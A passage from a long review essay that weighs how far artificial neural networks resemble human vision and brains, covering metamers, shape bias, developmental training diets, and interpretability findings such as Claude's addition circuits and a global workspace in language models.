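loss = classification error + λ₁ × (mismatch with the human maps) + λ₂ × (sum of squared weights).

The two λs set how much each addition counts. This training raised a vision transformer's alignment from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy on ImageNet by 4%. The increase in alignment is unsurprising, since the network had trained on maps of the same kind. It's more impressive that harmonised networks also became more like people in the animal experiment, which wasn't part of their training.

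Similar training also improved predictions of monkey neurons, which adds support for the function-space view. But harmonisation depends on people marking a huge number of photographs, so it doesn't show that a network would learn human strategies from an animal's experience and goals.

Supporters of the convergence view can also question whether the less human-like networks were really more capable. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that ImageNet has faulty labels and that some of the recent gains in accuracy may come from exploiting quirks of the dataset. If so, the networks they tested may have improved on ImageNet without getting better at seeing.

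### Pictures that only a network recognises

Researchers can also look for changes to an input that do not affect a network's response. Suppose a network's first step is to average two pixels. Pixels with brightness 2 and 8 then produce the same result as two pixels with brightness 5, so every later step also produces the same result for both pairs. Inputs that differ physically but produce the same response are called *metamers*.

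Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used this idea to compare networks with people:

1. They gave a network a natural image or sound and saved the activity at one stage.
2. They started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted it, without changing the network's weights, until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage.
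3. They asked people to identify the result.

If a network ignores only the differences that people ignore when they recognise objects, people should be able to recognise its metamers. A metamer of a dog can look odd and noticeably different from the original, as long as people can tell that it's a dog.

People chose from 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They recognised most metamers from the early stages of the networks, but did little better than guessing on those from the last stages. Many of these looked like noise, although the networks still classified them as the original object. The result was the same for all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments. When Feather and colleagues ran those experiments, three of the ten ranked in the top four on Brain-Score's neural benchmark.

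Noise that the network classified as a dog produced almost the same activity inside it as the image of a dog did. Networks usually can't answer "none of these", but adding that answer at the end wouldn't help much, because the information needed to choose it has been lost by then.

People also failed to recognise late-stage metamers from two networks trained to identify spoken words, and from vision networks trained without labels. Training on repainted photographs had reduced texture bias, but it didn't make metamers easier to recognise. A network can therefore pass the cue-conflict test and still ignore differences that matter to people.

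Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, made the metamers much easier to recognise, though still harder than natural pictures. Training on random alterations of the same size didn't have this effect. Feather and colleagues also compared two changes to the architecture. One network began with a stage modelled on the primary visual cortex, and the other blurred images before shrinking them to avoid distortion. Both resisted adversarial attacks equally well, but the network with blurring had much more recognisable metamers in its middle stages than the one modelled on the visual cortex.

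The researchers then tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Other networks usually couldn't recognise late-stage metamers from standard networks, and the metamers that were hard for other networks were also hard for people. Much of the difference between a network and people is therefore also a difference between that network and other networks. This counts against the convergence view, and also against any version of the alien-route view in which artificial networks share a single non-human way of seeing.

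Human brains might have private metamers too, but nobody can check, because that would require reading a person's brain activity in detail and adjusting a picture to match it. Feather and colleagues argue that private metamers are at least avoidable, since changing a network's training or architecture reduced them. They also point out that passing the test proves little by itself, because a system that copied its input would pass perfectly without being able to recognise anything.

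### The dispute over psychological experiments

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue that researchers rely too little on tests designed to expose differences between networks and people. They distinguish *prediction-based experiments*, which score a network on how well it predicts responses to a varied set of pictures, from *controlled experiments*, which change one property of the pictures to test a hypothesis. For example, one dataset in the Brain-Score benchmark includes photographs and line drawings so that researchers can isolate the role of shape. But Brain-Score averages the results across conditions, which hides how much each network depends on shape.

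"Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision" concludes that networks "account for almost no results from psychological research", even though many neuroscientists call them the best models of human vision. It also questions whether the human visual system was optimised for classifying objects.

The journal published 29 commentaries with the article. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, accept that networks often fail to reproduce what psychologists have found. They think the solution is to use tasks closer to those vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing to act. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) agrees with the criticism and adds that the problem is getting worse as networks grow, but also proposes ways to build better models. Both replies are close to the function-space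 view, because they attribute the failures to what networks have had to learn.

Other commentators defended networks more directly. Golan and colleagues described them as a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of one trained network counts against that network, not all networks. Spratling thought any serious model of vision should at least be able to process images, which most older psychological models can't do. Wichmann and colleagues saw no evidence that future networks couldn't overcome some of the limitations. They mentioned a transformer trained on four billion images that did much better on behavioural tests.

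The critics, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, replied in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (DNNs are deep neural networks). They say they never proposed abandoning networks, and that changing the networks' training and architecture was the first of four approaches they recommended. But they reject the requirement that a model work on photographs. Their example is JIM, a model that recognises only simple line drawings but reproduces people's sensitivity to how an object's parts fit together. That is a good reason to keep studying JIM, though it doesn't show whether the same mechanism could handle a cluttered photograph.

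A good score on familiar kinds of picture can mislead. In one experiment, a single pixel indicated the category of most training pictures, and networks learned to classify the pictures by that pixel. These networks would do well on any new picture with the same clue. A researcher would discover the problem only by removing or moving the pixel.

The debate about faces shows that even a controlled experiment can be hard to interpret. People are worse at recognising things upside down, and the effect is larger for faces than for other objects. Yovel and Abudarham reported the same pattern in networks. Bowers and colleagues replied that when networks had equal training on faces and birds, turning the pictures upside down affected both about equally. They contrasted this with most studies of people, which find a larger effect for faces even among experts on other categories. Yovel and colleagues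 suggest that even bird experts are better at recognising faces than birds. If they are right, the difference between the networks' results and people's comes only from how much practice each has had with each category.

Bowers and colleagues are right that controlled experiments reveal more about how a system works than an average score does. Their claim that networks explain "almost no" findings is harder to judge because it depends on which findings count. They accept a few successes, such as the finding that networks trained without labels, unlike those trained with labels, reproduced some illusions about how glossy a surface is.

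The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Nearly everyone wants to try better training, but they differ on whether it will be enough. Bowers and colleagues cite work in which networks failed to represent objects by their parts and the relations between them, even after being explicitly trained to. If other network designs fail in the same way, some human abilities will require a different architecture as well as different data.

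### Training on an infant's view of the world

Lu and colleagues tested how much of the difference in shape bias comes from visual experience. Networks normally train on sharp, colourful pictures from the start, but a newborn's vision is blurry, weak in colour and insensitive to faint contrasts. They combined measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and altered the training pictures to match each age, a sequence they call a *developmental visual diet*.

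The alterations had three parts:

- **Acuity:** They blurred the pictures, and reduced the blur with age. For a picture 100 pixels wide, eyesight of 20/600, roughly a newborn's, required a blur of 4 pixels. Normal adult eyesight required about 0.13 pixels.
- **Colour:** They mixed each picture with a grey version of itself, using the formula (1 − *S*) × grey + *S* × colour, where *S* rose from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood.
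- **Contrast:** They broke each picture down into waves of light and dark and deleted those that were too weak for the age. The threshold fell as the simulated child grew up.

In one version, each pass through the training pictures represented two months of life. The architecture and the training goal stayed the same, and all the tests used sharp pictures.

Ordinary training on 1.5 million photographs produced a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63%. A balanced version of the diet raised the shape bias to 0.70 and the accuracy to 65%. A stronger version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost about 4 percentage points of accuracy, and the strongest reached 0.90, within the human range. The balanced version also increased shape bias in eight other architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers.

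Lu and colleagues chose the settings for these versions partly for their shape bias, so a high score on that test isn't surprising. But they made that choice on a smaller collection and used the same settings on the larger ones. The networks also improved on other tests. For example, the balanced version was about twice as accurate as an ordinary network on the pictures most heavily degraded by noise, blur or bad weather.

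To find out which change mattered most, they trained networks with only some of the alterations.

| Alterations during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Acuity | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| Acuity, colour and contrast | 0.85 |

The large effect of contrast was unexpected because earlier work had focused on blur. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong contrasts mostly carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry texture. They trained only one network for each combination, so the small differences in the table may not be reliable.

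The network relied less on shape when the researchers used the same alterations in random order. This fits the explanation Kumar and colleagues gave for their skull networks, that what a network learns first affects what it learns later. Related evidence comes from children born with cataracts, who can have lasting trouble recognising how the parts of a pattern are arranged, even after surgeons remove the cataracts. Lu and colleagues think this may be because the children missed part of normal visual development.

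These results are good evidence for the function-space view. Changing the training pictures removed most of the network's texture bias, which had looked like a basic difference between networks and people, while the hardware, architecture and learning rule stayed the same. Supporters of the alien-route view have trouble explaining this unless they treat texture bias as a superficial difference.

A network with a human-like shape bias may still work differently from people, because shape bias measures which answer a network gives, not how it reaches it. Lu and colleagues found that their retrained network relied more on regions spread across the whole object, which suggests a more human-like strategy. Making metamers from such networks would be a harder test, since networks trained on repainted photographs failed it.

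The diet is also only a rough imitation of childhood. Babies don't learn from millions of labelled photographs, and Lu and colleagues say their method doesn't exactly reproduce what infants see. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) comes closer in some respects. Its networks learned without labels from videos of objects, with infant-like colour, sharpness and continuity over time. These networks also coped better with degraded pictures and showed some of the developmental patterns found in biological vision.

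### Multimodal and language models

Lu and colleagues also tested models that handle both images and text. They used IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene form a hidden shape. People find the shapes easily. The table gives each model's *shape recall*, or how often its answer matches the hidden shape.

| Model | Shape recall |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
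| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5% |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs | 14.3% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| ResNet-50, strongest developmental diet | 36.2% |

ChatGPT-4o, Gemini and Llama did worse than the much smaller ResNet-50 trained on the developmental diet, even though they were told to look for a shape. Newer models have since replaced all three and may do better, but the result still shows that a model can discuss pictures fluently and miss something obvious to people. The network trained on repainted photographs also did poorly, despite its high shape bias on cue-conflict pictures, so it had evidently not learned to recognise shapes as people do. Even the best network in the table missed most of the shapes.

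Reading offers a comparable test for language models. A model gives each possible next word a probability, and researchers can calculate the word's *surprisal*:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it).

The less probable a word is under a language model, the higher its surprisal, which is 3 bits for a probability of 1/8 and 10 bits for 1/1,024. If people read by making similar predictions, surprisal should account for how much they struggle with a sentence such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", where "fell" forces them to reinterpret what came before. Bowers and colleagues cite a large 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that surprisal did not explain this kind of difficulty. A model can therefore predict text very well without matching the difficulty people have in reading it.

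One possible reason is that people and language models learn language for different purposes. In another commentary, Houghton and colleagues point out that a child learning to speak is probably trying to communicate, not to predict the next word. Bowers and colleagues add that networks can learn kinds of language that people apparently can't. If so, the two differ greatly in what they can learn, even when they perform similarly on ordinary English. Researchers could investigate this difference by teaching both the same artificial languages.

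## Mechanisms found inside large trained networks

Mechanistic interpretability researchers look inside networks for the steps between input and output, which comparisons of answers or patterns of activity leave out. Some of the mechanisms they have found resemble human methods or brain circuits, and others don't.

### How researchers establish a mechanism

Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares understanding a network to working out what a computer program does without its source code. The weights correspond to the program's instructions and the activity to its memory. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means little until you know what x and y stand for, so researchers first look for *features*, the network's equivalent of variables.

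Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, you can't tell from its activity which one is in the picture. Researchers therefore look for features in combinations of neurons as well as in single ones. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns a long list of directions in the network's activity, so that adding up a few of them roughly reproduces the activity for any given input. To work out what a direction stands for, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

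Next they trace how features affect each other. In the simplest case,

contribution of feature A to feature B = activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B.

Working backwards from the output and keeping only the largest contributions gives a diagram of the computation for one input.

The diagram is still a hypothesis, because a network can contain information that it never uses. Researchers test the diagram by changing a feature while the network is running. Suppose a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. If a certain feature represents "spider", replacing it with the feature for "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6. Checking for this specific change is a much better test than removing the feature and seeing whether the model performs worse, since damage to almost any important part would make it perform worse.

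### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how one of its models adds 36 and 59. They found two paths working in parallel:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines rough values, such as "about 36" and "about 60", and arrives at something near 92.
2. The other path uses only the last digits. Since one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, the answer must end in 5.

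The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85. The units-digit path also operated in text with no written sum, such as a journal citation where the model had to infer the year from the volume number.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Claude probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and separately learned to add by predicting the answers to sums.

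The two methods can produce the same mistake. Someone who adds in columns and forgets to carry also gets 85, so researchers would need many mistakes to tell the methods apart. Forgetting to carry always makes the answer too small, and it can't happen in a sum with no carry, such as 32 + 54. A poor estimate can make the answer too large or too small in any sum.

People doing fast arithmetic don't always use the method taught in school either. Most adults remember that 6 + 9 is 15. When people judge whether a sum is right, they reject a wrong answer faster if it is far from the correct one, which suggests they have a rough sense of how large the answer should be. In 1984, Krueger and Hallford found that people also reject a wrong answer faster if it is odd when it should be even, or the reverse. In 1999, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues trained bilingual volunteers on sums in one language and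 tested them in the other. The volunteers were slower at exact sums in the untrained language but not at approximate ones, so exact and approximate arithmetic seem to depend on partly separate systems.

People may therefore have something like both of Claude's paths. But in these experiments they judged or chose between answers that the researchers supplied, so the results don't show that people produce a sum by combining an estimate with a last digit.

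People, too, can give mistaken accounts of their own thinking, as Claude did of its method. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare Claude's error to choice blindness. In the original experiment, people chose one of two photographs of faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other. Many didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected.

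### Addition in other language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models also separate a number's size from properties that repeat, such as its last digit. The models represent numbers along a helix, like points on a spring. A number's position along the length of the spring gives its size, and its position around the coil gives the repeating properties. The researchers propose that the models add by turning this helix, using the clock algorithm that small networks learn for modular addition.

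On a circle of ten digits, this gives the last digit of a sum, so 6 + 9 wraps around to 5. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* points out that circles alone would make some tasks difficult, because they don't readily show which of two numbers is larger. The part of the representation that tracks size can provide that information.

Some models combine several circles, as the small networks did. *A geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model that adds numbers to work out a month. For 6 + 8, the circle that repeats every 5 numbers gives 1 + 3 = 4, and the circle that repeats every 2 gives 0. Together they fix the last digit of the sum as 4, the only even digit that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. A circle that repeats every 10 gives the same digit directly.

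Another difference from column addition is that a language model writes its answer from left to right. In longer sums, it may therefore have to write the first digit before it has dealt with the carries from the right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that the models they tested look only one digit ahead. That is enough for 147 + 285, where the tens add up to 12 and produce a carry. It isn't enough for 147 + 255, where the tens add up to 9 and produce a carry only because the units do. The models failed on sums of this kind, and did even worse when adding more than two numbers. People have the same problem when they add from the left in their heads, but not when they add in columns from the right.

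These studies are good evidence that language models don't use the school method when they answer immediately. They are weaker evidence that models add by a route alien to people. Models and people may both separate size from exact digits, though adding digits by rotating them around a circle has no known human counterpart. A model that writes out its working may follow the school method on the page and still use circles for each small sum.

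### Features that also appear in brains

Some features in artificial networks have counterparts in brains. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) compare a language model feature that represents the Golden Gate Bridge to "concept cells" in the human temporal lobe, which respond to a particular person or landmark, such as Jennifer Aniston or the Sydney Opera House. They say that the circuits in language models differ from biological ones, but that both seem to build complex abilities by reusing simple parts.

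A feature for a famous bridge is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since any system that knows about the bridge has to represent it somehow. A less obvious feature would be stronger evidence. In 2021, Ludwig Schubert and colleagues described *high-low frequency detectors*, units in image-recognition networks that respond to borders with fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. These detectors help a network find the edge of an object against a blurred background, even if the two have similar colours.

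Schubert and colleagues studied which pictures excited the units and how the units were connected. In the previous layer, some units responded to fine detail and others to smooth areas. Fine-detail units on one side of the border and smooth-area units on the other excited a detector, while the reverse arrangement inhibited it. Similar detectors appeared in several networks with different architectures.

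Zhiwei Ding, Andreas Tolias and colleagues later found a related kind of neuron in the primary visual cortex of mice. They recorded neurons' responses to many pictures and trained a network to predict those responses. They used the network to design very different pictures that should all excite the same neuron, and tested the predictions by showing the pictures to the mice. Some neurons needed a fixed pattern in one part of their visual field but responded to a texture at any position within the other part. In natural images that excited these neurons, the boundary between the two parts tended to follow object edges where fine and coarse detail met.

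This is some of the best single-unit evidence for the convergence view, because the networks containing the detectors were not trained on mouse brain data. But the match isn't exact, since the network units are defined by fine detail on one side of a border and smoothness on the other, while the mouse neurons are defined by which side can vary. Researchers also know how the detectors are built in the network but not in the mouse, so the two could use different circuits to detect similar borders.

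### Language-selective units

Neuroscientists locate the language areas in a person's brain by comparing its responses to sentences and to lists of made-up words. In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues gave the same test to language models. They selected the small share of units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with made-up words and set their activity to zero. The models then did far worse on language tests, while zeroing the same number of random units had little effect. The selected units also matched recordings from the human language areas better than random units did.

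A test designed for brains can therefore find units that matter in a model, but this doesn't mean the model has a language area like a person's. In people, these areas sit alongside others for seeing, moving and planning, whereas nearly everything a language model does involves language. Removing random units is also a fairly weak comparison, because units that respond strongly to sentences may be more active overall, and removing very active units could do more damage whatever they represent. Removing equally active units that don't distinguish sentences from made-up words would be a better comparison.

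AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried tests that neuroscientists use to find brain areas for reasoning and for thinking about other people. They found specialised units in some models but not in others. If capable systems inevitably developed a similar division of labour, the results should have been more consistent.

### A global workspace in Claude

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s to explain how the brain makes information available for conscious use. In this theory, many specialised processes, such as those for analysing a face or keeping one's balance, run in parallel without our noticing. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace that all the other processes can read. We can then talk about that information, keep it in mind and reason with it. Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version in which neurons with long connections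 spread the selected information across the cortex.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They studied what the workspace does and took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

People can usually report what is in their workspace, so the researchers began by looking for activity that disposes the model to say a particular word, now or later. They call their method the Jacobian lens. Leaving out a rescaling step, it calculates

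word scores = W × J × *h*,

where *h* is the activity in one layer and W is the model's own table for converting its final activity into a score for each token. J measures how much a small change in *h* typically changes the final activity at the same position or later in the text. The researchers averaged J over 1,000 prompts, because a single prompt might reveal only how the model uses a concept in that context.

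Each token therefore has a direction in each layer. The researchers found that about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. *J-space* is their name for the part of the activity that such a small set can reproduce, and it accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer.

### What happens when researchers change the workspace

The spider and ant test described earlier is one of their tests. "Spider" appeared in the J-space although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required a similar unstated intermediate step, a swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

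Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space matters more than other activity. They identified the intermediate concepts by another method and divided each representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part produced the predicted answer in 61% of trials, although this part contained only about 10% to 15% of the variation. Swapping the outside part produced the predicted answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

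The theory also predicts that routine processing should continue without the workspace. When Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The information needed for routine writing evidently reached the output without going through the J-space.

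A similar separation appeared when Claude had to break lines of text at the right width. It did this well even though no character count appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked Claude for the count, the number did appear there, and when they changed it, Claude's answer changed too.

They then removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position in the text, except those for words the model was about to output. In the most extensive version, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, while accuracy on simple classification and multiple-choice questions barely changed. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the written steps partly replaced the workspace.

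The J-space may also help explain how a model can combine human-like reasoning with unfamiliar arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in successively later layers, the order in which a person would calculate them. A model could follow these steps while using separate paths for size and last digit within each one. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the J-space may give models only limited access to their own methods, but they say the evidence is still insufficient. Such limited access would help explain why Claude misdescribes how it adds.

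### How closely the workspace resembles the brain's

Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the J-space has the structure that the theory describes.

| Property | In people, according to the theory | In Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Neurons with long connections, most common in the prefrontal cortex and other areas that combine information | Directions in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, in the same units as other information |
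| Limited capacity | Three or four items on most estimates of working memory | About six unrelated words from a list across the layers, and one or two in any single layer |
| Broadcast | Long connections carry information to many areas | The next processing stage amplifies J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones |
| Sudden entry, or *ignition* | Activity jumps about a quarter of a second after a visible stimulus | A blend of two country names turns sharply into one or the other at about 38% of the depth |
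| Holding information over time | Loops keep the activity going | No loops within one pass, but attention can retrieve earlier activity |

Dehaene and Naccache objected that an early draft hadn't shown ignition. Gurnee and colleagues later added an experiment with blended country names, which partly answers this objection by showing that the model settles on one interpretation. They still don't know whether concepts compete for entry as sharply as they do in people. The estimate of 25 active directions also seemed too high, but many of these directions were related words for the same idea.

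A more serious gap is that Gurnee and colleagues have no evidence that Claude contains isolated, specialised processors outside the workspace. In the original theory, the workspace matters because it connects such processors. Every layer of a transformer can also read the residual stream, so some broadcasting comes with the architecture. The measurements show that certain information has an advantage within that shared system, which resembles the theory's workspace less than a hub connecting separate parts would.

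Researchers also can't easily tell in advance which tasks are flexible and which are automatic. Gurnee and colleagues chose tasks where the difference seemed clear, and they suggest that researchers could define a task as automatic for a model if it doesn't need the J-space. The theory's prediction would then be true by definition. The Spanish passage avoids this problem because, before anyone changed the model, it was already plausible that continuing a text is automatic and naming its language is flexible.

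Dehaene and Naccache also suggested tests from human psychology, including one in which a person has to avoid an obvious response. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages that implied a concept, such as France, and asked it either to name the concept or to name something else of the same kind. Removing the concept from the early part of the J-space hardly affected Claude's ability to name it, but when Claude was asked to name something else, it named the concept by mistake about five times as often. The theory therefore led researchers to an effect that ordinary tests of the model would probably have missed.

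Both groups suggest that brains and language models may have converged on the same solution to flexible reasoning. That is plausible as a claim about what the workspace does, but the evidence comes mainly from one company's models. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). However, all such models learn from human writing, in which people name ideas, explain their reasoning and answer questions about it.

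The function-space view explains one of the main differences particularly well. Claude's workspace consists mostly of words, whereas people can also think in images and movements. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model can act only by producing tokens. If so, a model that also generates images should develop a partly visual workspace, which researchers could test.

### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

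A mechanism found in one model may be an accident of its training. To see how much recurs across models, Nandan, Chou and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, each trained separately from scratch (*Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, 2025). They recorded every neuron's activity over 5 million tokens and looked for neurons in different versions that responded to the same text.

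With tens of thousands of neurons, some will match fairly well by chance. They therefore calculated

excess correlation = best match in the other model − best match after randomly mixing the other model's neurons.

A neuron whose best match was 0.80 before mixing and 0.25 after would have an excess of 0.55. Neurons with an excess above 0.5 counted as universal.

On average, 4.7% of neurons passed at the first training stage examined and 5.7% at the last. The result depends heavily on the threshold, since 11.3% passed at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. The term "universal" also overstates the result, because a neuron needed a match in only one other copy. The share with matches in all five can't be larger than these averages.

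Most universal neurons stayed universal as training continued, especially in the last layers, where over 90% did. Removing them substantially changed the model's predictions. Nandan and colleagues report that removing all the other neurons had little effect, which is hard to believe if it means removing about 94% of the total. This result needs an independent check before anyone treats the universal neurons as the core of the model's algorithm.

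The low share of matches makes it hard to apply *Contravariance Theory* to language models. If its conditions held here, most of the neurons that the task needs should have counterparts in the other copies. Either these models aren't close to minimal, their outputs don't match closely enough, or the correlation misses many real counterparts. The copies might still share features spread over several neurons, which Nandan and colleagues didn't examine. But models with the same architecture should be easier to match than a model and a brain, so researchers shouldn't expect to find brain counterparts for most individual neurons in a language model.

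### Published cases are a selected sample

Researchers publish the mechanisms they have managed to understand. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Gurnee and colleagues report that their lens sometimes produces words that make no sense to them, and they don't know whether these are noise or concepts they fail to recognise. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) say in *Understanding Large Language Models* that current methods are far from explaining everything language models do.

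This selection probably makes networks look more human than they are. Olah points out that defining features as meaningful properties people can describe excludes any that people don't understand. Researchers who find a direction for "spider" can name it, test it and publish a clear diagram, but they may have nothing to report if they find one that mixes hundreds of weak patterns. The vision models described earlier had many such unreadable dimensions, which mattered about as much as the readable ones.

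The selection can also favour surprising differences. Claude's method of addition attracted attention partly because it isn't the one taught in school, but its parts are easy to describe. A mechanism that was unfamiliar and hard to describe would be much less likely to appear in a paper. To estimate how common human-like mechanisms are, researchers would have to choose prompts at random, decide beforehand what counts as an explanation, and publish failures as well as successes.

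## What neuroscience can and cannot contribute to interpreting AI

Interpretability researchers can borrow methods, findings and theories from neuroscience. The methods include probes, with which researchers try to read a variable off internal activity; lesions, in which they remove a part to see what fails; and the similarity analyses described earlier. The findings concern particular circuits and codes, such as the ring of neurons that tracks a fly's heading. The theories explain why a brain would have such circuits, for example because it has to save energy.

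### What each position implies

| What researchers borrow | Alien-route view | Function-space view | Convergence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Useful, but expect variables that have no human name | Useful with inputs that suit what the network learned to do | Useful, and a match with a brain helps to explain what a feature means |
| Findings | Poor guesses | Good guesses where the task and pressures match | Good first guesses for any capable system |
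| Theories | Mostly ideas to rule out, except those that cover any limited system | Apply where the theory's conditions hold | Apply, apart from the biological details |

The methods row varies least because the methods don't depend on a network's likeness to a brain. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) describes a tool that separates the activity of dopamine neurons into components, one for how valuable an event is and another for how much it stands out. The tool is a kind of sparse autoencoder, a method that later became popular for interpreting language models. Sparse autoencoders can work on both brains and language models, even if the two share no algorithms, because single neurons in both often respond to several things at once.

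The positions affect how a researcher should use a method. A probe tests for a variable that someone has already named. If networks use alien algorithms, some of their most important variables may have no name, so researchers should rely more on tools that don't need variables to be named in advance, and expect many results to be unreadable. On the function-space view, the choice of inputs matters more. For example, holiday photographs would reveal little about a network that learned from medical scans. On the convergence view, comparing a network with a brain can help identify a feature. If part of a network behaves like neurons that respond to faces, it probably has something to do with faces.

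The positions differ most about whether findings about brains apply to AI. Suppose a robot's network must track which way the robot is facing. On the convergence view, a researcher should look for a ring circuit like the fly's, and has some reason to look for one in any capable system that represents direction. On the function-space view, a ring is a good guess for the robot, which does the same job as the fly, but a poor one for a chatbot that only discusses directions. On the alien-route view, the robot would track its heading by other means, so the search would probably waste time. Networks trained on the task did learn the fly's kind of circuit, which is evidence against the alien-route view in this case. Few other findings about brains have been tested as clearly.

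Theories can apply more widely than findings because they come with conditions for when they apply. According to the efficient coding hypothesis, brains represent things using as little energy as possible. On the function-space view, this should apply to a network if its training penalises activity or large weights, which a researcher can check in the training code. On the convergence view, a theory about what flexible reasoning requires should apply to any system that reasons flexibly, whatever its parts are made of. The search for a global workspace in Claude tested a theory of this kind. On the alien-route view, theories of animal thought mainly suggest what to rule out. Supporters of this view could still use a theory that follows from limited capacity alone, because such a theory doesn't depend on the algorithm.

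### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

When a method can be used on any network, its weaknesses can also show up in any network. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. The chip was used in the Apple I computer and is almost identical to the one in an early Atari games console. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors and recorded the chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, treating the games as behaviours and the transistors as neurons.

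| Method | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game, and the rest stopped only some games | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness | The examples examined had no direct role in setting it |
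| Average the activity across each region | Rhythms that resembled brain waves | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Predict one region's activity from another's past activity | Some real influences between regions | The method missed others |
| Summarise all the activity in six dimensions | Some dimensions followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | This reveals little about how the chip computes |

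The lesion results are the most misleading. The chip's transistors make up simple parts such as adders, and disabling one can stop only Donkey Kong from starting if the other games can start without that part. Someone who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that the chip contains transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording accept that the chip differs from a brain in ways such as being designed by a small team over a few years, behaving without randomness, and having less redundancy. They also say that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. Interpretability researchers can easily arrange this, for example by giving a language model thousands of sums. The study is therefore stronger evidence against applying standard methods to whatever a system happens to be doing than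 against the methods themselves.

The study also suggests that complete data may not be enough to understand a system. Jonas and Kording had the chip's full wiring diagram and every transistor's state, much as AI researchers have a model's weights and activity. They could simulate the chip perfectly, but their analyses didn't reveal how it works.

Removing parts in combination would reveal more, but a system with 20 parts has about a million combinations, and one with 40 parts has about a trillion. The Transmitter's *Trading places* cites proofs that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The article calls these barriers insurmountable, which seems too pessimistic, because real networks may be far from the worst case and researchers often need to understand only one behaviour.

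### Edits that succeed in the wrong place

Researchers often check whether they have found the right part of a model by editing that part. If changing a few attention heads makes a model more truthful, those heads seem to be where the model represents truthfulness.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this reasoning on Alpaca-7B, a small language model with 1,024 attention heads. They used 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Following an earlier study, they chose the 16 heads from which a probe could best distinguish true answers from false ones, and pushed the activity of those heads towards the pattern for true answers. This improved the model's answers, while doing the same to 16 random heads often made no noticeable difference. By the usual standards, these results would show that truthfulness was located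 in the chosen heads.

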